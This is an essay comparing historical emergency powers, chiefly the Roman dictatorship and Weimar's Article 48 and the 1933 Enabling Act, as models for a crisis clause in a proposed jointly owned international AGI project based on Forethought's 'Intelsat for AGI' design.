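# Constitutional emergency powers as models for a crisis clause in a joint AGI project

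## Why a joint AGI project might want an emergency clause

Emergency powers are powers that a government may use only in a crisis, and that it would otherwise lack or need somebody's consent to use. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for a few months at a time. Germany's Weimar constitution let the president rule by decree. In December 2025, the European Union used an emergency article in its treaty to take a decision that a single member could otherwise have vetoed. Some crises move faster than ordinary procedure, so somebody must be free to act without the usual permissions. The risk in all these arrangements is that whoever gets that freedom may not give it back.

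The same difficulty would arise in a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning one that several governments own and oversee together. No such project exists yet, and AGI has no agreed definition. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, gives a demanding one in its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It defines AGI as a system, or set of systems, that can do practically all the economically valuable work people do, for less money than even experts charge.

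Each of those governments would want a way to stop the others from doing something it could not accept. One way is a veto, which lets a single member or a minority block a decision by withholding consent. A fast-track clause suspends the veto in a declared crisis, allowing some body to act without the consents that the rules normally require.

### The Forethought proposal

Forethought's note also contains a detailed design for a joint project called "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Nine countries would found it. Five are members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because the supply of advanced chips depends on their industries. Other governments,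 including China, could buy in later as non-founding members, as could companies, though companies would have no vote. Members would agree to train the most capable models only within the project.

Each member's votes would be proportional to its equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", chiefly those that have agreed not to train frontier models on their own, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to non-founding members. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The core idea of the plan, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leave day-to-day management to the United States.

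Forethought calls a small number of decisions "major decisions". They include deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with the hardware can use to run it) and setting alignment targets (the basic values and limits that developers build into the system). A major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, each of which counts once whatever its share.

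A major decision needs the support of six of the nine founders, so any four can block it together, however much equity supports it. If the eight junior founders split their 15% evenly, any four of them would own only 7.5% of the project. The United States can block a major decision by itself, since all the other holders together have only 48%.

An appendix to the note turns the plan into a draft treaty but leaves out the founders' veto. The draft requires only two-thirds of the vote share for a major decision. How tightly that would bind the United States depends on who else holds votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need a little under 15 points from others, which the junior founders could just supply. But companies do not vote. If they bought the entire 23% on offer and the project counted only voting equity, the United States would hold 52 parts out of 77, about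 67.5%, and could pass the two-thirds mark alone. The same would be true on the first day, before anyone had bought shares. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so the omission may be only a slip, but it shows how much the constraint on the largest member depends on the founders' veto.

The plan also has safeguards besides voting. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches that shut the data centres down. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought wants the kill switches and split weights specifically to protect against an American seizure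 of the data centres once AGI exists. As a side effect, any four founders could block decryption by withholding their parts of the weights. They would then have a physical veto as well as a legal one, and changing the voting rule would not remove the physical veto. The draft treaty provides for neither the kill switches nor the split weights.

All of this is a proposal, and Forethought does not currently plan to pursue the research further. No government appears to have put forward a jointly owned AGI project in the months since. The closest thing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which the French presidency announced on 2 December 2026 in Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland plan a non-profit laboratory whose shareholder would be a consortium of states. The shared ownership resembles Forethought's scheme,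 but the purpose and scale differ. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* lists models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research, but not AGI. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives initial funding of just over €1 billion and a start in the second quarter of 2027, whereas Forethought expects the largest single training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

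A joint AGI project would make little sense without the United States, which has so far chosen looser forms of cooperation. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reported that the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to speed up science with AI. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* covered a declaration on protecting supply chains that it signed with nine partners. Elsewhere, governments have talked more about supervising AI than about building it. In Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders asked United Nations members to consider a new institution that would set standards and bring governments together when AI systems cross agreed thresholds. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the call.

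### The dilemma

Suppose the project exists and follows Forethought's full set of rules. Its analysts report that a rival state is weeks away from a system that could do most AI research by itself, and that nobody could catch up after that. The project has a model that might keep pace. Deploying it counts as a major decision. The United States and four other founders vote in favour, but the remaining four withhold consent because the safety tests have months to run, so the project does not deploy the model.

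Whether the four are right depends on whether the analysts are correct and the model is safe, which the voting rule cannot establish. If both are true, the veto has given the rival its lead. Forethought counts the risk of falling behind because of added bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of a joint project compared with a purely American one. If the analysts have exaggerated, or the model is dangerous, the four are using the veto as intended. The warning would probably come from the government with the largest intelligence services and the most to gain from approval.

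A fast-track clause would let the five go ahead, but it would also create a risk of capture, in which one member or group uses temporary crisis powers to gain lasting control of an institution. In this design, the United States is the most likely member to do so. It already has a majority of the votes and half of the data centres, and a lower threshold in emergencies would shift control of the project further towards it.

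Capture might also be much harder to reverse here than in a state, where courts, elections or a revolt can sometimes undo it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that somebody must decide what the AGI is for and whose instructions it follows, and by default that would be the project's governing board. AGI might then improve itself into something far more capable within a short time (an "intelligence explosion"), and the project could disarm other powers or prevent them from building a system of their own. Whoever controlled the board would control something close to a world government. Forethought calls this speculative but thinks that nobody can yet rule it out. It concludes that several governments should share control, under an arrangement that is openly temporary. Its draft treaty would require the members to agree on definitive terms within five years of the arrival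 of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

An emergency is most likely just before or after AGI arrives, which is also when a few months of unchecked control would be most valuable. A six-month time limit that seriously restrains a finance minister may not restrain someone who can use those months to settle who governs afterwards.

The founders may still want the clause, because a government that believes its survival is at stake may break a treaty that gives it no lawful way to act, and it will then act without any limits. Legal theorists have long debated whether emergency action should stay within the law, and *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* sorts them into two camps. Legalists hold that the law itself must supply the response to a crisis, and they surround emergency powers with constraints. Extralegalists hold that a serious enough crisis calls for action outside the law. A fast-track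 clause takes the legalist approach. An extralegalist could object that nobody can draft a clause for a crisis nobody has foreseen, and that having such a clause encourages people to find emergencies. Both objections are partly empirical, and states' use of emergency powers over more than two thousand years provides evidence on them.

### Six questions for an emergency clause

Emergency powers differ so much in wording and setting that comparison needs a fixed set of questions. Six cover most of what matters.

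1. **Who declares the emergency?** The declarer may be a president, a parliament or a vote of the members. If the United States could declare one alone in the scenario above, the other founders' veto would survive only for as long as Washington found it convenient.
2. **Who holds the powers?** The holder is whoever exercises the extra powers once the declaration is made. Where declarer and holder are the same person, nobody else has to believe in the crisis.
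3. **What do the powers cover?** Permission to deploy one model against one threat is a narrow power. Permission to take every major decision is a wide one, and the widest of all is permission to change the rules themselves.
4. **How long do they last?** Some powers end on a fixed date unless somebody renews them, under what lawyers call a sunset clause. Others last as long as the crisis does, which leaves open who judges that it is over.
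5. **What is the default rule?** This is what happens if nobody votes. Either the power lapses, and its supporters have to find a majority to keep it, or it continues, and its opponents have to find a majority to end it. The same assembly with the same opinions can produce opposite results under the two rules.
6. **Who can end them?** A right to end an emergency is worth little if the holder can dismiss the body that has it, or if using it takes more votes than opponents could ever gather.

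The effect of each rule in an emergency clause depends on the others. A short time limit does little if whoever holds the power can also declare the next emergency, and a broad power may be tolerable if a hostile majority can withdraw it the next day. Researchers have tried to measure such combinations across countries. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* builds an Indicator of Emergency Powers from six elements of constitutional emergency provisions and uses cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar cases, to sort emergency constitutions into six types.

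The source of the powers also matters. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) distinguishes emergency powers set out in a constitution from those granted by ordinary statute. The drafters of a constitution usually answer the six questions in calmer times, before they know who will hold the powers, and an ordinary majority cannot change the answers during a crisis. A statute can be tailored to the crisis at hand, and the legislature that passed it can repeal it. But a legislature may pass it out of fear, and it tends to stay in force until someone makes the effort to remove it. The Weimar president's decree powers belong to the constitutional kind and the American National Emergencies Act of 1976 to the statutory kind. Abraham Lincoln's first measures in the American Civil War fit neither very well, because he acted before Congress had met and asked for its approval afterwards.

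In a joint AGI project, the founding treaty would take the place of the constitution, and a resolution of the board of governors would take the place of the statute. Forethought's draft treaty makes little distinction between the two, because amending the treaty requires two-thirds of the vote share, the same as other major decisions such as deploying a model or choosing a contractor. A majority large enough to deploy a model in a crisis could therefore add a fast-track clause to the treaty first.

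## The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had no written constitution, so its emergency office, the dictatorship, rested on custom. Cicero and other late writers described the rules of an ideal Republic, which often differ from what earlier Romans did. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, therefore works out the office's rules from the record of individual dictators. Unlike a modern dictator, a Roman dictator was a lawful official with one job, and the Romans expected him to leave office once he had finished it.

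In a normal year, two consuls led the state. Voters elected them for one year, and each could veto the other. Other elected officials ran their own areas of government and mostly did not report to the consuls. The Romans limited power this way to make it hard for anyone to become king, but the limits also made it hard for the city to act quickly under one commander when an enemy army was close.

### How the office worked

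An appointment normally began when the Senate, a council of former officials with no formal power to command, advised one or both consuls to appoint a dictator. The consuls could refuse, but Devereaux finds only one occasion when they did, in 431 BC. One consul then chose the dictator. If both were in the city and could not agree, they drew lots for the right to choose. A consul could name anyone except himself, so one who wanted the office needed his colleague to appoint him. A voting assembly may then have confirmed the dictator's right to command, but Devereaux knows of no case in which it refused.

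Under this procedure, one person declared the emergency and another served as dictator. It also gave consuls a reason to appoint dictators sparingly, because a dictator outranked the consul who appointed him.

Every dictator was appointed for a specific task, most commonly to fight a war. Other tasks were to hold elections while both consuls were away, end civil unrest, or perform a ritual that needed a high-ranking official. In 216 BC, after the battle of Cannae had killed a large part of the Senate, the Romans appointed a dictator just to enrol new senators. A dictator had almost complete power within his task, but not necessarily outside it. He chose a deputy, the master of the horse. The consuls and other officials kept their posts, and in practice he needed their cooperation. He could not make laws alone, but he could ask an assembly to pass them.

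Scholars disagree about whether a dictator had power over the tribunes of the plebs, the officials who protected ordinary citizens and could veto acts of government. Devereaux says he did not. The political theorist Andreas Kalyvas argues in *Dictatorship* that a dictatorship could suspend the tribunes' veto, along with a citizen's right to appeal against punishment. Ancient writers support both views, but they describe tribunes threatening to veto elections held by a dictator, which suggests that the veto survived in at least some cases.

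On the traditional account, the dictatorship ended when the dictator had finished his task or after six months, whichever came first, so the power lapsed by default. Devereaux thinks the short term also gave an ambitious dictator a reason to resign early, since he could achieve little in a few more weeks but would earn a reputation for public spirit by solving the crisis and stepping down. Cincinnatus, the most famous dictator, resigned after 15 days in 458 BC. He, or perhaps a relative, held the office in 439 BC and resigned after 21 days.

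### How often the Romans used it

Devereaux counts about 85 dictatorships, held by roughly 70 men, between 501 and 202 BC. The legal theorist Lukas van den Berge, in *Aims and Methods of Legal History*, counts 88 for the same period. Neither gives the share that were military, but 20 of the dictatorships, all during the first two wars against Carthage, were solely to hold elections, so no more than about three-quarters can have been appointments to fight. The early dictators were mostly generals, while later ones were often extra officials who filled a gap in a busy year.

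Much of the early record may be invented. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* puts about 20 dictatorships before 367 BC and quotes a historian who considers many of them extremely doubtful. The historian thinks only the first of the five traditionally attributed to the general Camillus has a serious claim to be real. The record is more reliable after 366 BC, when the office also became more regular, so roughly 65 dictatorships are fairly well attested.

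The story of Manius Valerius, traditionally dated to 494 BC, shows how the office was meant to work, though it is hard to separate history from legend. Rome was at war with its neighbours, and the plebeians, the citizens outside the old ruling families, were in revolt over debt. Valerius became dictator, won the war, and then urged the Senate to compromise with the plebeians. When it refused, according to Livy, the main ancient source, Valerius told the senators that he could not settle the internal dispute with powers he had received for a military problem. He resigned early, and the people applauded him.

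Livy wrote more than four centuries after these events, and van den Berge notes that he wanted above all to give his readers examples of good and bad character. Livy also knew of a rival tradition in which Valerius was the first dictator. The speech is almost certainly Livy's own composition, and nobody can verify his account of the campaign, so the story is better evidence of what later Romans thought a dictator should do than of what happened. According to *Dictator* (2022), a review of Mark Wilson's book of the same name, Livy and the Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus both believed that the limits of the office came from the first dictators' conduct rather than from any rule.

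### Machiavelli's defence

The best-known argument for the office comes from Niccolò Machiavelli, in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of the *Discourses on Livy*, which he wrote between 1514 and 1519. He argues that republics act slowly because their officials need one another's consent, and in a sudden danger the delay may be fatal. A republic without a dictator or a similar office must then either keep to its laws and perish or break them to survive. Breaking them may work the first time, but it sets a precedent for later lawbreakers, whose motives may be worse. Machiavelli concludes that a republic should have a lawful way of acting fast before it needs one.

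Machiavelli also answered critics who blamed the office for Julius Caesar's tyranny. He argued that they had mistaken the title for the source of Caesar's power, which was his army. A man with an army would have found another title if that of dictator had not existed. Machiavelli thought the danger came from powers that citizens take for themselves, and that powers the people grant by free vote do no harm.

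He thought the dictatorship was safe for three reasons. The term was short. A dictator could decide without consulting anybody and punish without appeal, but his authority did not extend to taking power from the Senate or the people, or to replacing the city's institutions. And the Roman people were uncorrupted, by which he meant roughly that they put the public good before loyalty to any powerful man.

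According to Kalyvas, later admirers of the office found gaps in this account. Spinoza disliked giving one person what was essentially a king's power, even briefly, and proposed a council too large for its members to conspire. Rousseau followed Machiavelli closely but never said who in his ideal republic would declare the emergency.

### Why the dictatorship disappeared, and what took its place

After 202 BC, the Romans appointed no dictators for about 120 years, although they had plenty of crises. The main reason is that their wars had moved to Spain, Greece, Africa and Syria. No enemy was likely to appear outside the city within days, and a six-month command was too short for a campaign overseas. Instead, the Senate sent out proconsuls, who held a consul's powers of command without being consul. With more commanders available, one consul could usually stay in Rome to run the elections,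 so the Romans no longer needed dictators for that either. Wilson adds that the nobility had come to prefer acting together through the Senate over trusting one man with the most serious tasks.

A proconsul had much in common with a dictator. Van den Berge points out that within his province, a proconsul faced no colleague's veto and hardly any other check. But his command could last for years, and several men could hold such commands at once. This was close to normalisation, in which emergency powers become ordinary, permanent law, though nobody seems to have planned it.

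For crises inside the city, the Senate developed a different tool, which historians call the "final decree" (*senatus consultum ultimum*). The Senate first used it in 121 BC against Gaius Gracchus, a former tribune whose reforms had divided the city. The senators advised the consul Lucius Opimius to see that the state came to no harm. Opimius took this as permission to use force, and Gracchus and many of his supporters died. The following year a tribune prosecuted Opimius for killing citizens without trial, but he was acquitted. But when Cicero, as consul in 63 BC, relied on a final decree to execute five men for conspiracy, his enemies drove him into exile for it five years later.

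The decree was quicker than a dictatorship, but it dropped most of the customary limits. It did not appoint a new official for a single task, and it set no term. Nobody had to resign at the end, because the consuls remained consuls. Since the Senate could only advise, the Romans never agreed whether the decree gave a consul any power he had lacked before, and a consul learned whether he had acted legally only if someone prosecuted him afterwards. The decree also worked only if the consuls were stronger than their opponent. When the Senate passed one against Caesar in January 49 BC, he responded by marching into Italy.

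### Sulla and Caesar

The two men who revived the title had already taken the city by force. Lucius Cornelius Sulla first marched on Rome in 88 BC, as consul, after his enemies had taken away his next command. He marched on it again after several years of war in the east, and won control in 82 BC. By then one consul was dead and the other had fled. Custom called for an *interrex*, an official who served for five days and could only hold elections. Sulla made the interrex propose a law naming Sulla dictator, with the task of reforming the constitution, which no earlier dictator had been given. Sulla's soldiers were killing his opponents by the thousand, and the assembly passed the law out of fear.

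Sulla's dictatorship met neither of Machiavelli's first two conditions. His appointment had no time limit, and he could make laws without an assembly, expel senators and ignore the tribunes, powers no earlier dictator had. Devereaux considers this a new office under an old name. The German jurist Carl Schmitt later built a theory on this difference between a dictator who protects a constitution and one who makes a new one.

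The third condition is harder to test, because "uncorrupted" is vague enough to explain any result after the event. Devereaux gives a more concrete account of what had changed. The early dictators led citizen militias for a few months, too short a time to win an army's personal loyalty. Sulla had held commands for three years running when his soldiers first followed him to Rome, and for several more when they did so again. Caesar had led his army in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC. On this account, long commands outside the dictatorship had corrupted the soldiers, and a time limit on the dictatorship could not have prevented that. Machiavelli would probably have agreed, since he blamed the length of commands for Rome's loss of liberty.

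Sulla resigned after roughly three years, although no formal limit required him to. Wilson believes that Sulla was trying to follow the example of the old dictators and left once he thought his work was complete. His own lieutenants soon began to undo his reforms, but the precedent for unlimited dictatorship survived him.

Caesar became dictator in 49 BC, when a friendly official again proposed the appointment as a law. His first dictatorship lasted 11 days. He received another in 48 BC and one of ten years in 46 BC, and early in 44 BC he became dictator "in perpetuity". Wilson argues that the Latin word, *perpetuo*, may have meant only "without interruption", so Caesar could still have stepped down when he chose. Even on that reading, nobody else could decide when the emergency was over. Caesar also had Sulla's power to make laws by himself, and he threatened the tribunes with violence if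 they got in his way. A group of senators murdered him on 15 March 44 BC.

Machiavelli was right that the office did not give these men their power. Both had marched on Rome before becoming dictator, and the votes that appointed them were not free. Devereaux argues that they wanted the title because each hoped an old name would make his rule look legitimate. The title did not do this for either man. Sulla's name became a term of abuse, and Caesar's permanent appointment helped turn the conspirators against him. Mark Antony then carried a popular law that abolished the dictatorship and made accepting it punishable by death, but this did not save the Republic. In 22 BC the first emperor, Augustus, refused the dictatorship because he had already found other ways to hold absolute power.

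### Law or custom

For about three centuries before Sulla, no dictator seized the state. The usual explanation is that the office had legal limits, especially the six-month term. Van den Berge traces this view to Theodor Mommsen, the nineteenth-century historian who turned Roman practice into a system of constitutional law. Mommsen held that a dictator had to leave office when the consul who had appointed him did, and after six months at the latest.

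Drawing on the legal historian Marc de Wilde, van den Berge argues that informal restraints mattered more than formal ones. De Wilde found that six of the 94 recorded dictators had stayed well beyond six months, and he found no sign that anyone objected. The Romans seem to have insisted instead that a dictator stay no longer than he needed to. Wilson reaches a similar view from different figures. In the 66 cases he examined, only one dictator tried to stay on after his mandate had ended.

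The evidence against a six-month rule is weaker than it looks. The Romans may have had one that most dictators kept, and Livy wrote so long afterwards that his silence about complaints does not prove there were none. Wilson argues that Sulla would not have broken a real six-month rule, because doing so could have invalidated all his acts. This argument is also weak, because Sulla took office under a new law with no time limit, which could have exempted him from any older rule.

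Better support comes from the political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar, whose work van den Berge also uses. Machiavelli and many later writers believed that a dictator could not change the constitution. Lazar lists seven dictators who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government, often to settle civil unrest. This need not contradict Devereaux, who says only that the early dictators could not legislate alone. But it removes one of the formal limits Machiavelli relied on, because a dictator with an assembly's support could change the system he was supposed to protect.

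The rules of the dictatorship were no more secure than the constitution, because an assembly could change them by vote and no higher law could invalidate the result. In 217 BC, during Hannibal's invasion of Italy, the people forced a deputy on the dictator Fabius Maximus and later voted to give the two men equal powers. Fabius soon had to rescue his colleague from defeat. An assembly also voted to appoint Sulla.

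The informal restraint that van den Berge stresses most is *fides publica*, or public trust. The Romans treated *fides*, or keeping faith, as a legal principle, a moral duty and a goddess with her own temple. An official held his powers on trust, and a serious breach could bring legal consequences as well as disgrace. Devereaux recounts a case from 249 BC that shows how this kind of pressure could work. After the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher failed in command, the Senate told him to appoint a dictator. Angry at this, he chose his freedman, a former slave who could not have stood for any ordinary office. The appointment broke no rule and was valid, but the freedman still had to resign.

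Kalyvas is more sceptical of Roman good faith and follows Dionysius in treating the dictatorship as a weapon that the patricians, the old ruling families, used to put down the plebeians. If so, the trust that restrained a dictator was mainly trust among the men who shared out the offices, and it may have done little for everyone else. The cases fit this reading only in part. Dionysius wrote after Sulla, and Sulla's cruelty probably coloured his view of earlier dictators. Valerius pressed the Senate to compromise, and the dictator of 368 BC won the plebeians over with major concessions. Wilson finds that dictators in civil conflicts generally acted as arbitrators, though they did crush the leaders of revolts. Kalyvas still has a point about whose trust mattered, because a senator who stayed in office too long would lose the respect of people whose opinion could affect his career. A custom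 of this kind gives less protection to people without that influence.

Van den Berge draws an encouraging lesson from this history. He thinks emergency powers can exceed ordinary legal limits and still be bound by principles of justice, so a government need not step outside the law to act. But his evidence also supports the less encouraging conclusion that, if the restraint that made the Roman form safe came mostly from custom, a state does not get it by copying the outside nomination, single task and six-month term. The Romans were the first to find this out, when Sulla revived the office at a time when nobody alive had seen a dictator resign. His dictatorship is not a clean test, because he changed the form of the office as well as the setting, but the old customs were too weak to stop him from changing the form.

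Some restraints on the early dictators are easier to copy than public trust. The dictators had no army of their own, needed an assembly to make laws, and worked among officials who would still be in office after they had gone. A constitution can keep whoever holds emergency powers from also controlling the means of retaining those powers, even though it cannot make leaders honourable.

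## Article 48 of the Weimar constitution and the Enabling Act

Unlike the Romans, the Germans who founded a republic after the First World War wrote their emergency powers into a constitution. An elected assembly adopted it in the town of Weimar in 1919. Article 48 let the president take emergency measures on his own and gave parliament the right to cancel them. By the end of 1933 the republic had become a dictatorship, and historians still disagree about how much Article 48 was to blame.

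### What the article allowed

Voters elected both the parliament, called the Reichstag, and the president, who served for seven years. The president appointed the chancellor, who led the government and had to resign if the Reichstag withdrew its confidence. A second chamber, the Reichsrat, represented the states of the German federation, or Reich.

Article 48 set a loose condition for emergency action. Public order and security had to be "seriously disturbed or endangered", in the translation in German History in Documents and Images' *The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*. The president could then take the measures needed to restore them, using the army if necessary. He could also temporarily suspend seven basic rights, which protected personal liberty, the home, private correspondence, free expression, assembly, association and property. He had to inform the Reichstag without delay,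 and it could annul his measures by a simple majority.

The president therefore both declared the emergency and held the powers that came with it. He needed the signature of the chancellor or a minister, but he could dismiss a chancellor who refused. The article set no time limit, so a measure stayed in force until the president withdrew it or the Reichstag voted against it. This default favoured the president. Removing him before his term ended required a two-thirds vote of the Reichstag and then a referendum. If the voters backed him, he counted as re-elected and the Reichstag faced new elections.

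Article 48 also provided for a law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one. Reichstagsprotokolle's *Ausnahmezustand*, an entry in the index to its debates, shows that deputies adopted a resolution on the subject as late as the 1930 budget. Without that law, nobody had defined a "measure" or said whether an economic problem could endanger public order. Governments settled both questions in their own favour and began to make economic law by decree. The framers had expected presidents to use the article only in the rarest cases, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Caricature of Heinrich Brüning (July 11, 1930)*.

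### From exception to routine

The first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 often. In *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, Morsey (2010) counts 136 emergency decrees between 1919 and 1923, as well as six enabling acts, laws by which the Reichstag lent the government the power to legislate. Ebert faced armed revolts and the collapse of the currency, and he generally acted in agreement with the government and the parties in parliament.

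His successor, Paul von Hindenburg, was a field marshal and a monarchist. In 1930 he issued five decrees and the Reichstag passed 98 laws. Schneider's *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (1953) gives 42 decrees and 34 laws for 1931, and 60 decrees and five laws for 1932. The Reichstag sat on 94 days in 1930 but on only 13 in 1932.

Ebert issued more decrees in total than Hindenburg did in these three years, so the number of decrees is a poor measure of the danger. Ebert's decrees supplemented the work of a Reichstag that was still passing laws and could have stopped him. By 1932, Hindenburg's decrees had largely replaced the Reichstag's lawmaking.

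### July 1930

The last government with a majority in the Reichstag broke up in March 1930 over how to pay for unemployment insurance. Hindenburg then appointed Heinrich Brüning, of the Catholic Centre Party, to lead a government without a majority. Brüning survived his first vote of confidence. Time magazine described him arriving for it with a red leather briefcase, which everyone knew held an order dissolving the Reichstag, already signed by Hindenburg.

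The threat failed in July, when Brüning needed to cover a budget deficit. Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *July 1930* gives the chronology. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected his tax bill by 256 votes to 193, and Hindenburg put a modified version into force by decree. On 18 July the Reichstag used its right under Article 48 to annul the decree, by 236 votes to 221. Brüning immediately had Hindenburg dissolve the Reichstag. On 26 July, with no parliament sitting, Hindenburg reissued the measures in slightly different form.

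Article 25, which was not an emergency provision, gave the president the power to dissolve the Reichstag. An election had to follow within 60 days, and the new Reichstag could take another 30 to meet, so a president could govern by decree for up to three months with no Reichstag sitting to annul his decrees. Article 25 allowed only one dissolution for the same cause, but this limit was weak because every new decree could supply a new cause.

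Whether Brüning and Hindenburg broke the constitution is disputed. German History in Documents and Images' *Passersby Read Election Posters for Various Parties Campaigning for the Reichstag Election* calls it unconstitutional to enact by decree a bill that the Reichstag had just rejected. Reissuing a decree that the Reichstag had annulled is even harder to defend. But the president had the power to dissolve the Reichstag, and nothing in the constitution stopped him from doing so in response to an annulment.

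The election on 14 September made matters worse. Adolf Hitler's Nazi party won 18.2% of the vote and became the second-largest party, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *September 1930*. Because the Communists gained too, forming a governing majority was practically impossible.

After that, the threat of dissolution was usually enough to stop the Reichstag from repealing decrees. In December Hindenburg signed another large package of them. A newspaper report of the time, Star (Christchurch)'s *Political Crisis Occurs in Germany* (1930), said correctly that the government was relying on the other parties' fear of Hitler. The Social Democrats had led the revolt in July and still disliked Brüning's policies, but they voted against repeal because it might have brought another election, as Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1930* explains. The motions to repeal failed by 292 votes to 254.

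In September 1932 the government moved to dissolve the Reichstag before it could vote to repeal a decree. Brüning had fallen in May, and his successor, the conservative aristocrat Franz von Papen, had hardly any support in the Reichstag. On 12 September the Communists moved to repeal two of his economic decrees. According to Weimarer Republik e.V., this caught Papen off guard, and he placed a dissolution order on the desk of Hermann Göring, the Nazi who presided over the Reichstag. The order's stated reason was the danger that the Reichstag would demand the repeal of a decree. Göring ignored it and held the vote, which Papen lost by 512 to 42. The government treated the result as void because the order had come first, and the decrees stayed in force.

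### Prussia and the Reichstag fire

Papen had already used Article 48 against another check on his power, the government of Prussia. Prussia had about three-fifths of Germany's people, and a coalition led by the Social Democrats controlled its police. On 20 July 1932, he used an emergency decree to remove its ministers, claiming that they could not keep order, and took over as commissioner.

The ministers went to court instead of resisting. In October the State Court in Leipzig, which heard disputes between the Reich and the states, ruled partly in their favor. The commissioner could run Prussia's administration for the time being, but he could not cast the state's votes in the Reichsrat. Schneider quotes the court's reasoning that a commissioner depended on the Reich and so could not represent a state against it. The ruling lasted just over three months, until 6 February 1933, when Hindenburg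 signed a new decree that took away the Reichsrat votes as well. Hitler had become chancellor a week earlier. The ministers sued again but dropped the case when they resigned in March.

The legal magazine Justice blames the constitution for creating no body that could judge whether the president was acting lawfully. This is slightly overstated, since the State Court overruled part of a decree. But a new decree undid its judgment, much as a reissued decree had undone the Reichstag's vote in 1930.

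Hitler came to power without using Article 48. Hindenburg appointed him chancellor on 30 January 1933 under the ordinary rules, in a coalition where the Nazis held a minority of the ministries. Two days later Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag again, so no parliament was sitting when the Reichstag building burned on the night of 27 February. The government blamed a Communist conspiracy. The next day Hindenburg signed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which suspended all seven rights that Article 48 allowed the president to suspend. The decree applied until further notice and let the Reich government take over the powers of any state that failed to keep order.

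In the last week of an election campaign, the police could now arrest opponents without charge and close newspapers. In early March the government also used the decree to install commissioners in the states that the Nazis did not yet control. Morsey says that the decree created a permanent state of emergency and remained the real basic law of the Nazi state. One of Hindenburg's officials later claimed that it was soon repealed, but Schneider points out that nobody ever repealed or even narrowed it.

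### The Enabling Act

The Nazis and their nationalist allies won 340 of the 647 seats on 5 March, enough to pass ordinary laws. Hitler wanted an enabling act that would let his government make laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution, which required a constitutional amendment. To pass one, two-thirds of all deputies had to be present and two-thirds of those present had to vote in favour.

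The first obstacle to passing the act was attendance. The 81 Communist deputies were in custody, in hiding or otherwise shut out. If the 120 Social Democrats and the small Bavarian People's Party had also stayed away, too few deputies would have remained for a valid vote. The interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, proposed a change to the Reichstag's rules that would count deputies absent without an excuse as present and let Göring decide which excuses were good enough. The Centre Party and the smaller parties of the middle accepted this. Schneider thinks the Reichstag abandoned the constitution at that moment, before it voted on the act.

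The trick was not needed, because 538 deputies came. The vote on 23 March was 444 to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. Twenty-six of their deputies were missing because the police had arrested them or they had fled. The second reading took about three minutes and the third about one.

The Centre's leaders had asked Hitler for a written promise to restore the rights suspended in February. Brüning later recalled that Hitler and Frick kept assuring them the letter was on its way, but it never came. Schneider doubts Brüning's memory of the timing but agrees that Hitler misled the party.

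Schneider also argues that the threats around the vote did not destroy the deputies' freedom to decide, because the Social Democrats faced at least as much pressure and still voted no. Their courage shows that refusing was possible, but it hardly shows that the others voted freely. The exclusions also mattered more than the margin suggests. With so many opponents missing, the bill would have passed even if all 72 Centre deputies present had voted no, whereas in a full Reichstag the Centre could have defeated it.

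The Reichsrat approved the act the same evening without debate. Schneider finds the clearest legal defect in this vote. A constitutional amendment also needed a two-thirds majority in the Reichsrat, so 23 votes could have blocked it. Commissioners appointed by the Reich controlled at least 20 votes that they had no right to cast, but Schneider could not establish whether the unlawful votes reached 23.

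The act came with several safeguards, which reassured some of those who voted for it:

- **The government.** The powers would lapse if another government replaced the present one. When the nationalist leader Alfred Hugenberg left the cabinet in June 1933, lawyers decided that it was still the same government as long as Hitler led it.
- **The Reichstag.** No law made under the act could affect the Reichstag as an institution. In July the government banned every party except its own, and the Reichstag survived as an audience for Hitler.
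- **The Reichsrat.** It had the same protection. The government took control of the states that appointed its members, and abolished it in February 1934.
- **The president.** His rights were to remain untouched, but the chancellor could now issue laws without his signature. On the eve of Hindenburg's death in August 1934, the government merged his office with Hitler's.
- **The time limit.** The act would expire on 1 April 1937. The Reichstag, by then entirely Nazi, renewed it in January 1937 and again in January 1939. When it was about to run out in May 1943, Hitler extended it by his own decree.

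An earlier enabling act shows that such limits could work. The act of October 1923 was to lapse if the government or the parties in it changed. When the Social Democrats left the coalition about three weeks later, the act lapsed, and the next government had to ask the Reichstag for a new one. The 1933 act left out the condition about the parties. If it had kept that condition, Hugenberg's departure should have ended Hitler's powers, though it is hard to see who would have enforced that by June 1933.

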